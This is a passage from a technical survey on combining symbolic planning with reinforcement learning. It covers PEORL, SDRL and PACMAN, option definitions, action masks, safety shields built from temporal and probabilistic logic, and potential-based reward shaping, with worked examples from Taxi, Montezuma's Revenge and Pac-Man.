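PEORL uses R-learning, which doesn't discount later rewards. It keeps two estimates for each state and action: a value $R(s,a)$, and a gain $\rho^a(s)$, which it subtracts from the reward as a baseline. When an option ends after collecting a total reward $r$, the learner updates both:

$$R(s,a) \xleftarrow{\alpha} r - \rho^a(s) + \max_{a'} R(s',a')$$

$$\rho^a(s) \xleftarrow{\beta} r + \max_{a'} R(s',a') - \max_{a'} R(s,a')$$

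Here $x \xleftarrow{\alpha} y$ means that $x$ becomes $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha y$. The same updates run on the individual actions inside the option. The quality of a plan $\Pi$ is the sum of its gains:

$$quality(\Pi) = \sum_{\langle s,a,s'\rangle \in \Pi} \rho^a(s)$$

The second update shows why this sum is a sensible measure. Once the estimates have settled, each gain equals the option's reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. When the gains along a plan are added, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the total reward plus the value of the last state minus the value of the first. The sum therefore ranks plans with the same start and equally valued end states by total reward, which is also how Yang and colleagues define the best plan.

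Two further laws bring the gains into the action description:

```
default rho(s,a) = INF
a causes quality = C+Z  if s, rho(s,a) = Z, quality = C
```

Under the first law, an action that the agent has never tried has a very large gain. The second adds up the gains along a plan. The learning loop then works as follows:

1. The solver finds a plan that reaches the goal and meets the current quality requirement. At first there is no requirement.
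2. The agent executes the plan's options one after another and updates $R$ and $\rho$.
3. PEORL adds the new gains to the program as facts, which override the default.
4. It calculates the quality of the plan and requires the next plan to be better.
5. If no plan meets the requirement, the loop ends and the last plan is the result. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

Suppose there are two routes to the goal, and the agent has measured a quality of −12 for the first. The second contains an untried step, so its predicted quality is very large and the solver chooses it. The agent hits an obstacle on this route and measures a quality of −40. The requirement is now "better than −40", which the first route meets. After the agent takes the first route again, the requirement returns to "better than −12". Neither route meets it, so the loop ends with the first route.

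DARLING generates its plans once and adds more only when the agent reaches a state that no plan covers, whereas PEORL can move on to longer plans whenever the measured quality of the short ones leaves room for improvement. Yang and colleagues did not prove that R-learning with options converges, so the evidence that the loop finds the best plan is experimental.

### PEORL's experiments

In the Taxi problem, a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. The reward is −1 for each move, 20 for a correct drop-off, and −10 for a pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues compared PEORL with Q-learning, a hierarchical learner with hand-written options, and a planner without learning, using 10 random starting configurations. PEORL collected more reward than the other two learners because its rules excluded wrong pick-ups and collisions with walls.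 The planner without learning did best, since the shortest plan was also the best one. PEORL tried longer plans before returning to the shortest after about 1,000 episodes.

In a second version, the taxi received a reward of 30 at the destination if it had passed through square (4,4). PEORL discovered this, while the other three methods never did. The rules did not mention the reward, but the modeler had already singled out the relevant square by including a fluent that recorded whether the taxi had visited (4,4).

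The grid with the door also contained obstacles that carried a penalty of 15 or 30 and were not in the rules. Over 1,000 episodes, PEORL learned to avoid them and to operate the door reliably. The planner without learning did worst. It recovered from each failed attempt at the door by replanning, but kept failing just as often.

### SDRL: the same loop with images

PEORL stores its values in a table, which is impractical when the state is an image. SDRL, by Lyu and colleagues, divides the work among three components:

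- The **planner** uses BC rules and an ASP solver to produce a sequence of subtasks.
- The **controller** trains a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values, to carry out each subtask.
- The **meta-controller** scores the subtasks by how well the controller performs them, and runs R-learning on the scores.

The controller learns from an intrinsic reward, which the system generates itself:

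$$r_i(\tilde{s}') = \begin{cases} \phi & \text{if the subtask is complete in } \tilde{s}' \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde{s}'$ is the new image, $\phi$ is a bonus, and $r$ is the reward from the environment. The meta-controller uses an extrinsic reward that depends on the success rate $\epsilon$ over the last 100 episodes:

$$r_e(s,g) = \begin{cases} -\psi & \text{if } \epsilon < 0.9 \\ r(s,g) & \text{if } \epsilon \geq 0.9 \end{cases}$$

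The constant $\psi$ is a large penalty, and $r(s,g)$ is the discounted reward the agent collects from the environment during subtask $g$. So a subtask the controller can't perform reliably gets a low score, even if it would be valuable once learned.

SDRL also drops PEORL's fixed goal state, and its only goal is to find a plan of higher quality than the last. Lyu and colleagues tested the difference in a Taxi problem with a coupon worth 10. The reward for delivering the passenger started at 50 and fell by 5 after each stage of 2,000 episodes. From the eighth stage, when the reward reached 15, the best policy was to collect the coupon and ignore the passenger. SDRL switched to this policy, but PEORL kept delivering because its goal required it. In the first stage, however, SDRL learned more slowly than PEORL because it had to discover that deliveries were worthwhile.

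### One subtask in *Montezuma's Revenge*

The first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* contains a key worth 100 points and doors, one of which earns 300 points when the player opens it. Reaching both takes more than 200 actions. Lyu and colleagues described the room with six locations, and wrote software to find the player, the skull, the ladders and the platforms in the image. This gave 13 possible subtasks. The subtask "from the lower left ladder to the key" goes through the loop like this:

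1. Nobody has tried the subtask, so its default gain is very large. The planner includes it in a plan that leads from the middle platform down the lower right ladder, across to the lower left ladder and on to the key.
2. The state mapping turns it into an option. It can start in any image that shows the player at the lower left ladder without the key, and it stops when the player has the key. The software can check this by testing whether the player's outline overlaps the key's.
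3. The controller trains a network for the subtask, with a reward of 1 for reaching the key and −1 for losing a life.
4. Until the success rate reaches 90%, the meta-controller gives the subtask a score of −100. After that, the penalty disappears.
5. R-learning converts the score into a gain, and the planner uses it for the next plan. The subtask stays in the plan, and the planner looks for subtasks to add after it.

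The controller never reliably learned the subtask "from the lower right ladder to the right door, with the key", so the subtask's gain fell and the planner stopped using it. The planner instead reached the door through the middle platform, which required two easier subtasks. Another subtask reached a success rate of 90% and then dropped back to 0, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to the instability of deep Q-networks.

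In 10 runs, the agent learned to collect the key after about 0.5 million samples and reached the room's maximum of 400 points after about 1.5 million. The controller learned 10 of the 13 subtasks, and the final plan used seven. The baseline, a hierarchical learner called hDQN whose subtasks are objects to reach, did not reliably score 400 points even after 2.5 million samples. Lyu and colleagues think their subtasks were easier to learn than hDQN's, so the comparison reflects both the planner and the difference in subtasks.

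### Later results on the game

SDRL's maximum of 400 points is for one room of a much larger game. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet and colleagues, 2019), which returns to promising earlier states and explores from there, averaged more than 43,000 points on the whole game without game-specific knowledge and more than 650,000 with it. It has no symbolic planner, but the higher-scoring version also relies on a hand-written state mapping, which groups states by level, room, keys and position. *TopoExplore* (2026), another exploration method, uses the same groups and reads these values from the game's memory.

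Methods without such knowledge still need many more samples than SDRL. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a method that rewards the agent for improving its predictions made progress within 20 million steps, while RND, an older exploration method, needed 50 million. Scores on this game can also be misleading. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a bug in the middle room of each level. A player who jumps from the rope to the skull's platform with a key loses the key and collects a reward. The key in the first room reappears, so the player can repeat this indefinitely without exploring further.

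### Adding human feedback

Lyu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Human-Centered Data-Driven Planner-Actor-Critic Architecture via Logic Programming*, replaced R-learning with an actor-critic method. The actor is a policy $\pi_\theta$ that gives each action a probability, and the critic estimates the value $V$ of each state. After every step, the critic calculates how much better or worse the result was than expected:

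$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The actor then changes its parameters by $\beta\,\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$, where $\beta$ is a step size, so that an action becomes more likely if $\delta$ is positive and less likely if $\delta$ is negative. If a person comments on the step, their feedback replaces $\delta$ in this update, but the critic still learns from the environment's reward.

The system, PACMAN, also connects the learner to the planner differently. For every state and time step, it draws an action from the actor's policy and adds it to the ASP program as a fact. The solver may use an action only if the rules permit it and the program contains the matching fact. For example, suppose an agent in the leftmost of three squares wants to reach the rightmost. If the draw for its square is "left", the solver leaves the agent there for that time step and checks the draw for the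 next one. If left and right are equally likely, finding the two-move plan takes four time steps on average. As the actor improves, it draws good actions more often, so the solver finds good plans more often.

PACMAN was tested on a four-room grid and on the Taxi problem, with 10 runs each. The tests left out half of the feedback, reversed 30% of it, or did both. The baselines were two methods that add feedback to the reward and a version of PACMAN without its planner. PACMAN learned faster than all of them and varied less between runs, apart from an early phase in which it tried long plans.

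Misleading feedback hardly affected PACMAN. In the Taxi problem, a passenger gave the wrong location, which led the other methods to attempt pick-ups there. PACMAN avoided this because its rules allow a pick-up only where the passenger is. Feedback replaces $\delta$, so the actor learns nothing from the reward on steps that receive feedback. A teacher who keeps giving bad feedback could therefore mislead the actor wherever the rules exclude no actions.

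### When a skill can start and stop

PEORL and SDRL define an option by two complete symbolic states. An office robot that delivers coffee while carrying mail would therefore need a different option from one that carries only coffee. Later systems define options more broadly so that the robot can reuse them. They include Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues, in *RePReL* (2021), and Lee, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models*. Applied to the action of delivering coffee, their definitions work out like this:

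| Definition | Can start | Stops | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | In one symbolic state | In one symbolic state | Only for the same two states |
| Illanes and colleagues | Anywhere | When the robot is at the office | Also for delivering mail |
| Kokel and colleagues | When the robot has the coffee | When it has delivered the coffee | For delivering any item |
| Lee and colleagues | Wherever the action's preconditions hold | Where its effects hold, along with the preconditions it does not change | Whatever else is true in the state |

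Illanes and colleagues ask the modeler to write a stopping condition for each planned action. Delivering coffee and delivering mail both stop at the office, so they share an option. Each step of experience updates all the options, including those the robot is not using. The partial-order plans described in the previous section leave the order of the options open.

In an office grid, the agent trained on four tasks in sequence. On the last task, the learner with a partial-order plan needed 70,000 training steps to find routes about 10 steps longer than the best ones. A learner that could choose any option at any time needed at least 1.8 million for similar results, though its final routes were only about 5 steps too long. Q-learning found the best routes after 3.85 million. These results match the paper's theorem that, if the rules are accurate, a fixed sequence of options can never beat a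 partial-order plan, which can never beat a free choice of options. Restricting the agent to a plan shortens training but may lead to worse solutions.

In a second grid, based on the game *Minecraft*, the rules were not quite accurate. An agent that carried a piece of wood across a tool bench turned the wood into a plank, even if it needed the wood. The partial-order plan did no better than the free choice of options. The learner did much better when the system checked after each option which part of the plan could still reach the goal and continued from there, but it still did not find high-quality policies.

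Illanes and colleagues also show that a badly chosen reward can stop an agent from following a correct plan. If every step has a penalty of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the total discounted penalty for waiting forever is only 10, so an agent would rather wait than cross a square with a penalty of 15 on the way to the goal. Without discounting, the penalty for waiting forever is infinite, and the agent crosses the square.

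Kokel and colleagues reduce what each option has to take into account. The modeler writes statements about which facts influence which others, such as:

```
pickup(P): {taxi-at(L1), at(P,L)} --> in-taxi(P)
```

Whether a pick-up succeeds depends only on the positions of the taxi and the passenger, so the policy for `pickup` can ignore the destination and all other passengers. With three passengers, four possible pick-up points and four destinations, a 25-square map has 25 × 16³ = 102,400 states. The pick-up policy needs only 25 × 4 × 2 = 200, where the factor of 2 records whether the passenger is already in the taxi. The smaller problem provably has the same optimal values if the statements about what the pick-up depends on are correct.

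Experiments compared RePReL with the fixed-sequence version of Illanes and colleagues' method on four grid problems, with five runs each. On the first office task, RePReL reached the best reward in under 10,000 steps, while the other method had not reached it after 30,000. After learning to deliver one passenger, RePReL could deliver two or three without further training.

Lee and colleagues derive the options directly from the planning operators, so nobody has to write stopping conditions. But an option might reach its goal by spoiling something else, for example by dropping a key that the robot needs later. They therefore penalize changes to facts that the planned action should leave alone. The intrinsic reward in state $s$ is

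$$\bar{r}(s) = \sum_{v} c_1\,\mathbb{1}[L(s)[v] \neq F[v]] + c_2\,\mathbb{1}[s \notin \beta]$$

where $L$ is the state mapping, $F$ contains the facts that should stay the same, $\beta$ is the set of states where the option stops, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are negative numbers. The first term counts the facts that have changed, and the second charges for each step until the option is complete. This is soft guidance, since the option may still drop the key if the alternative is worse.

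The tests covered four grid problems with keys, doors and up to nine rooms, with at least five runs per method. With the learning algorithm PPO and a separate network for each option, the system was the only one that made consistent progress in the larger problems. With double deep Q-learning and one shared network, the same planner and rewards led to no notable progress even on the simplest problem, which suggests that dividing a task well is not enough if the learner can't master the parts.

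None of these three systems returns learned costs to the planner. Lee and colleagues replan before every option, but always with the same rules, so a slow route stays in the plan. Each option also learns to finish its own subtask efficiently, even if doing so leaves the robot badly placed for the next one.

### Robot manipulation and other work since 2025

*SLAP* (Liu, Li and Eysenbach, 2025) lets the learner add actions that the planner did not have. In one task, a robot has to put a block on a spot occupied by a tower of other blocks. Its programmed skills are picking up, placing and moving, so the planner unstacks the tower one block at a time. SLAP finds a faster way. The robot picks up the target block, knocks the tower aside with its arm and puts the block down.

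To find such shortcuts, SLAP first simulates the programmed skills on training tasks and records which symbolic states they reach. It then lists pairs of states that no single skill connects, such as "holding the block, spot occupied" and "holding the block, spot clear". Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states, SLAP discards those where random movements from the first state reach the second too rarely. It then uses PPO to train an option for each remaining pair, with a reward of −1 per time step.

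When the robot gets a new task, the planner simulates the programmed skills and the shortcuts together and chooses the sequence with the shortest execution time. If a shortcut fails in the simulation, the planner leaves it out. Learning thus affects the plan through measured execution times, much as it does through the gains in PEORL. Each shortcut's policy receives only the objects involved in the facts that change between its start and end states, so it also works when the scene contains other objects.

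In four simulated robot environments, SLAP cut plan length by more than half compared with planning alone. It also solved more tasks than reinforcement learning with or without a hierarchy. The method needs a simulator that accurately predicts the results of a shove, both for training and for planning. The test with random movements may also discard useful shortcuts that require precise motion, since the robot would rarely complete these by chance.

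*Inverse Manipulation through Symbolic Planning and Residual Operator Learning* (2026) uses learning only for the part of a task that the planner can't finish. A robot has to return a cube to where it was before a push. Scripted picking and placing restores three of the four required conditions, and a learned policy then moves the cube to within 1 cm of its original position. The scripted part alone succeeded in 10% of attempts, and adding the learned policy raised this to 90%. Random movements in place of the learned policy succeeded in 50%, so the planner had often brought the cube close to its target.

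Other recent work addresses planning with skills whose results are uncertain or hard to describe. In *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning-Based Skill Insertions for Task and Motion Planning* (2025), Liu, de Winter and colleagues derive the logical description of each learned skill from data and refine the plan when a skill has an unexpected effect. *Symskill* (2025) gives each operator conditions that must hold while its skill runs, whereas Lee and colleagues only penalize violations. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) trains skills from demonstrations and predicts the result of a whole skill in one step. After each skill, the robot observes the scene and plans again.

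Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026) present LLM-SOARL, the closest successor to PEORL and SDRL, in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It still requires each plan to be better than the last, but uses PDDL and learns the action descriptions from experience. A random policy explores until the symbolic state changes, and each new change becomes a candidate option. A language model then labels the option. For example, if the robot had coffee before the change and has delivered it afterwards, the label is `act(coffee,office)`.

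The system stores options with a high enough success rate under their labels. When it later finds an option with the same label, it compares the stored policy with the new one and uses the more accurate. Yao and colleagues report that this reduced the experience needed in an office grid and in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they again used only the first room.

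## Blocking forbidden actions at every step

The systems in the previous section use rules to choose subtasks, but the agent still learns each option's policy by trial and error. In SDRL, for example, the agent had to lose a life to learn that a jump was fatal. A filter can instead check every action against a rule before the agent carries it out.

### Action masks

The simplest filter is an action mask, a rule that takes the current state and an action and returns whether the agent may choose that action. The preconditions in the door program from the first section could serve as a mask, since they exclude `goThrough(d)` whenever the door is closed.

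Many neural learners use a policy network, which gives each action a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions that each have a score of 1 and therefore a probability of 0.25. If the third action is invalid, masking replaces its score with a large negative number such as $-10^8$. Its probability drops to almost 0, and the others rise to about 1/3 each.

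The mask also affects learning. A policy-gradient method changes the scores so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. If the agent chooses the first action and collects a return of 1, the scores change in these proportions:

| | Action 1 (chosen) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

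Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is the correct gradient for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

Researchers tested masks in a strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. The agent selects a unit by its position, and on a map of 24 by 24 squares, usually only 2 of the 576 positions held a unit it could command. With a mask, the agent solved the task after 9% of the training steps on the smallest map (4 by 4) and 18% on the largest. Penalties for invalid actions worked on the smallest map, but on the larger ones the average return never exceeded 1, compared with 40 for the mask. A naive version that applied the mask when choosing actions but not when computing the update needed 49% of the steps on the largest map. When the researchers removed the mask after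 training, the return on that map fell from 40 to 17.

### Shields from temporal logic

A rule that considers only the current state can intervene too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank that holds up to 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, while 0 to 1 litre flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. At 95 litres the tank is still within its limit, but if the valve opens then, the tank may overflow before the valve can close again.

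The safety rules are formulas in linear temporal logic, where `G` means "at every step" and `X` means "at the next step":

```
G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)
G((open and X close) -> XX close and XXX close)
G((close and X open) -> XX open and XXX open)
```

The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds. Software translates the formulas into a safety automaton, a state machine that reads each observation and action and enters an error state when a rule is broken. In this example, its states record the valve's position and how recently the valve moved. A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how the water level can change.

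Combining the two automata gives a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent then picks an action. The solver starts with every state except the error states. It then repeatedly deletes any state where, for some observation, no action leads to a remaining state, until no more can be deleted. The states that remain form the winning region, from which the agent can always stay safe. The shield allows only actions that stay inside this region.

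In the tank example, the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow add 6 litres, so the level could reach the forbidden 100 litres from 94, but only 99 from 93. A single answer set cannot establish this limit because it represents only one possible course of events, and the shield has to cover all of them.

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions, so it is a mask that looks ahead. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with a policy that has already finished training. The learner can submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. When the shield rejects an action, that action can receive either a penalty, which teaches the learner to avoid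 it without ever trying it, or the reward earned by the substitute. In both cases the final policy may still pick unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### When the guarantee holds

The learner cannot break a rule, however badly it has learned, if these conditions hold:

- The abstraction includes everything the real environment can do. It may include more, and it needs no probabilities.
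- The shield receives correct observations.
- The starting state lies in the winning region.
- The shield is active at every step, during training and afterwards.

If the tank leaks and loses 3 litres per second, the level falls faster than the abstraction permits. The construction counts such a run as a win for the agent, so the shield allows every action from then on.

To preserve the usual convergence results, the learner must also observe the shield's state. Otherwise, the same water level would sometimes allow two actions and sometimes one, with nothing in the learner's observations to distinguish the two cases.

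Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation. But it does so regardless of how likely the violation is, even if the chance is one in a million.

In one experiment, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15 by 9 grid while an opponent circled the centre. Computing the shield took 0.6 seconds, and only learners without a shield received negative rewards. Just one learner found the best path. It used a shield, ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for actions the shield rejected.

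### A shield with a threshold

Where some risk is unavoidable, no winning region exists. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore calculate a risk $v(a)$ for each action. This is the probability of a violation if the agent takes $a$ and then always makes the safest choice. The shield allows $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot v(a) \leq \min_{a'} v(a')$$

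With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. Suppose a robot can choose between three corridors with risks of 2%, 3% and 10%. The limit is 4%, so the shield blocks the third corridor. If the safest action had a risk of 10%, the shield would allow risks of up to 20%. The safest action is always allowed, so the robot always has an action it can take. But if one action has no risk, such as standing still, the shield blocks every action with a nonzero risk for any $\delta > 0$.

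*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an absolute threshold instead. Its shield allows an action if the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps is high enough. If no action qualifies, it allows those close to the safest.

Neither rule limits the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or one that causes an accident with probability 0.1. In the third, an accident with probability 0.1 is unavoidable. Suppose the total risk may not exceed 0.2. A single risky action leads to a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so it passes an absolute threshold of 0.2. It also passes the relative test with $\delta = 0.5$, because 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1.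 But a policy that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, which exceeds the limit.

One remedy is a risk budget. The safest policy has a risk of 0.1, which leaves a budget of 0.1. The first risky action uses 0.09. The second would use 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, because the agent has a 0.9 probability of reaching the state where it would take that action. The total, 0.171, exceeds the budget, so the shield blocks the second action.

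Even a budget cannot solve the problem completely. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room offers a safe action and one that certainly causes an accident. If the limit on accident probability is 0.5, a policy may choose the dangerous action in one room but not in both. The robot enters only one room in each run, so the shield cannot observe what the policy would do in the other. Heck and colleagues prove that, for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always enforce the limit without interfering with some policies that respect it.

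*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees that the safety limit holds throughout training, but it enlarges the state and action spaces, which may slow learning. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a range of possible models from data instead of requiring a known one, and its guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*. Whether a ghost catches the player depends on their positions and not on which dots remain, so the shield needed a model of about $10^{12}$ states instead of $10^{50}$. It looked 10 steps ahead, and computing it for the largest maze took about six hours on one processor core. The results cover 300 training episodes:

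| Maze | Average score without shield | With shield | Games won without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, 1 ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, 2 ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, 3 ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, 4 ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps of foresight were too few to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player.

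### Probabilistic logic shields

Sensors are rarely certain, and the shields so far treat an observation as true or false. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, write the safety rule in ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language with a similar purpose to P-log. A simplified version of their driving example looks like this:

```
0.5::act(accelerate); 0.5::act(brake).
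0.8::obstacle(front).
0.9::crash :- obstacle(front), act(accelerate).
safe :- \+ crash.
```

The first line contains the learner's current policy, and the second contains the output of a neural network that interprets the sensors. The sign `\+` means "not". Accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and braking is always safe here. The shield multiplies each action's probability by its safety and rescales the results:

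$$\pi^+(a|s) = \frac{P(\text{safe}|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe}|s,a')\,\pi(a'|s)}$$

The probability of accelerating falls from 0.5 to 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22, and the probability of a safe step rises from 0.64 to 0.84. If every safety value is 0 or 1, the formula gives an ordinary action mask. Values in between give soft guidance, and *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) notes that agents can then learn from the unsafe actions they occasionally take.

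ProbLog compiles the program into a differentiable arithmetic circuit, so the policy gradient passes through the safety rule to the network. The method also adds a loss of $-\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s)$, which makes the policy itself safer. A deterministic shield that rejects actions while the learner updates its unshielded policy has the same flaw as naive masking, and the learner may settle on a poor policy.

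In three games, with sensors more than 99% accurate, this method had 51% fewer violations than a learner without a shield and 24.5% fewer than one with a deterministic shield. Its returns were 4.5% and 6.5% higher, respectively. In a car-racing game, the learner with the deterministic shield had 18% more violations than the one without a shield, even with perfect sensors, because the shield's rules did not account for the car's inertia.

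Looking further ahead reduces violations but soon takes too much computation. In a game with moving ghosts, extending the rules from one step to three lowered normalized violations from 0.82 to 0.57. With four steps, the circuit grew from 116 to 373,676 elements, and evaluating it took 27 seconds instead of 0.01.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, learn the long-term risk from experience instead. They apply the shield to options, and estimate the probability that a whole option $o$ runs safely:

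$$P(\text{safe}|s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{safe}|s,a)\left(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe}|s',o)\right)\right]$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option stops in the next state. The method updates the estimate after each step, much as in Q-learning, and needs only the one-step safety values that the ProbLog program already provides. In a simulated town where the agent involuntarily repeated its last move 30% of the time, this cut violations by 75% compared with a one-step shield. Training the estimates beforehand raised the reduction to 98%, but required a separate phase of data collection. The experiments used predefined options, correct rules and noise-free sensors.

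### Learning which facts hold

A mask also needs to know whether its preconditions are true, which is hard if the state is an image. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn this during training. Their system, NSAM, still requires a person to write the preconditions, such as "write a 1 here only if the row and column contain no 1", and constraints, such as "no cell contains two numbers". It then works as follows:

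1. Before training, software compiles the constraints into a circuit that gives every impossible combination of facts a probability of 0.
2. A neural network reads the image and sets the circuit's parameters, which determine the probabilities of the remaining combinations.
3. NSAM takes the most likely combination, masks every action whose precondition fails in it, and rescales the other probabilities.
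4. After each move, NSAM receives one label, which states whether the move violated a constraint. The network learns from these labels.

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.3 that a neighbouring cell contains a 1, and a probability of 1 that all other relevant cells are empty. The estimated probability that writing a 1 is allowed is then 0.7. If the action is labelled a violation, the loss is −ln(0.3), or about 1.2, and training raises the probability that the neighbouring cell contains a 1. This also changes the estimates for other actions that depend on the same fact. In a test with a single recorded violation, NSAM lowered the probability of four actions, while a learner with a penalty lowered only the probability of the recorded action.

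The researchers compared NSAM with other methods on 16 puzzle tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the final reward and, in brackets, the share of training episodes with a violation:

| Task | PPO without rules | Probabilistic logic shield | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 Sudoku | −5.2 (100%) | −3.3 (18.3%) | 2.7 (4.3%) |
| Placing 10 queens | −0.6 (100%) | −1.6 (98.2%) | 1.0 (1.5%) |
| 5 × 5 Sudoku from images | −2.2 (100%) | −1.4 (53.7%) | 0.8 (2.5%) |

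NSAM's violation rate was at most 6.1% on any task. However, if the network misclassifies a digit and the mask blocks a legal move, the agent cannot try that move to get a label that would correct the error, so it has to learn from other moves that involve the same digit. The mask also does not account for later moves, so a legal number can still make a Sudoku unsolvable.

### When the agent cannot observe the state

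In a POMDP, the shield has to rely on what the agent could have inferred. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use the belief support, the set of states still possible given the agent's actions and observations. The shield allows an action only if every belief support that could follow is in the winning region. For example, if a gas leak is possible, the shield blocks switching on the light, however unlikely the leak is. The model needs no probabilities, but it must include every transition that can happen in the real environment.

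Blocking forbidden actions at every step can be too cautious when perception makes mistakes. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, estimate from labelled data how often a classifier confuses states, and express each error rate as an interval. Their shield allows an action only if its probability of being safe reaches a threshold under every belief that fits the intervals. If these beliefs give probabilities between 0.85 and 0.95 and the threshold is 0.9, the shield blocks the action. The method with a guarantee was too slow for their largest models, and the faster sampling method has none.

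A shield of this kind can also block every action. This sometimes happened to a simulated taxiing aircraft in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), although the shield improved its safety.

### Dangerous actions and useless actions

A shield removes dangerous actions, while a restriction derived from plans, such as DARLING's partial policy, removes actions that do not help reach the goal. Carr and colleagues describe an agent that can enter one of three regions. Region A is harmless but has no way to the goal, region B always leads to the goal, and region C carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that chooses at random enters B in a third of the episodes. A shield that only prevents disasters removes C, so the agent still spends half its episodes in A. If the shield also requires that the goal stay reachable, it removes A as well, and the agent enters B from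 the first episode.

The difference between restricting a learner to plans and shielding it is much larger in a big state space. In DARLING's 20 by 20 grid, the plans left 106 of 1,526 possible moves. If one square contained a hole, a shield would block only the four moves into it, leaving more than 1,500, so the learner would still have to search the whole grid for the goal. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, Alshiekh and colleagues found that a shield that made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out did not speed up learning. The gains in *Pac-Man* were large because being caught ends the game, so avoiding ghosts gave the learner longer episodes to learn from.

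Restricting an agent to the actions in its plans does not keep it safe. DARLING's rules are optimistic, so its partial policy would include a short route through blinding sunlight if a plan used it, and the learner would discover the danger only by getting lost. A system can combine this restriction with a shield, but the shield may block the only route in the plans. The planner must then search again without the blocked action, or the agent will have no action left.

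## Advice that the learner can override

The symbolic layer can express a preference as extra reward, a higher probability of trying an action, or guidance for a tree search. A preference never leaves the agent without an action, because the learner can still try everything the environment allows. Experience can correct a wrong preference, but how long that takes depends on how the preference is expressed.

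### Extra reward that cancels out

Suppose a delivery robot receives a bonus of 5 whenever it arrives at the right door. It can step away, come back and collect the bonus again, without ever delivering anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. Each state gets a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

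$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the door has a potential of 5, all other states have 0 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent gets a shaping reward of 4.5 for reaching the door and $-5$ for leaving it. The $-5$ comes one step later, so it is discounted to $-4.5$ and the two rewards cancel.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Let $G$ be the discounted reward from the environment between the first state $S_0$ and the last state $S_T$. With the extra reward, the total is

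$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(R_{t+1}+\gamma\Phi(S_{t+1})-\Phi(S_t)\right) = G-\Phi(S_0)+\gamma^T\Phi(S_T)$$

The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, with the same discount. If terminal states have a potential of 0, the last term disappears, and the total differs from $G$ only by $\Phi(S_0)$, whatever the agent did. For the best policy this gives

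$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

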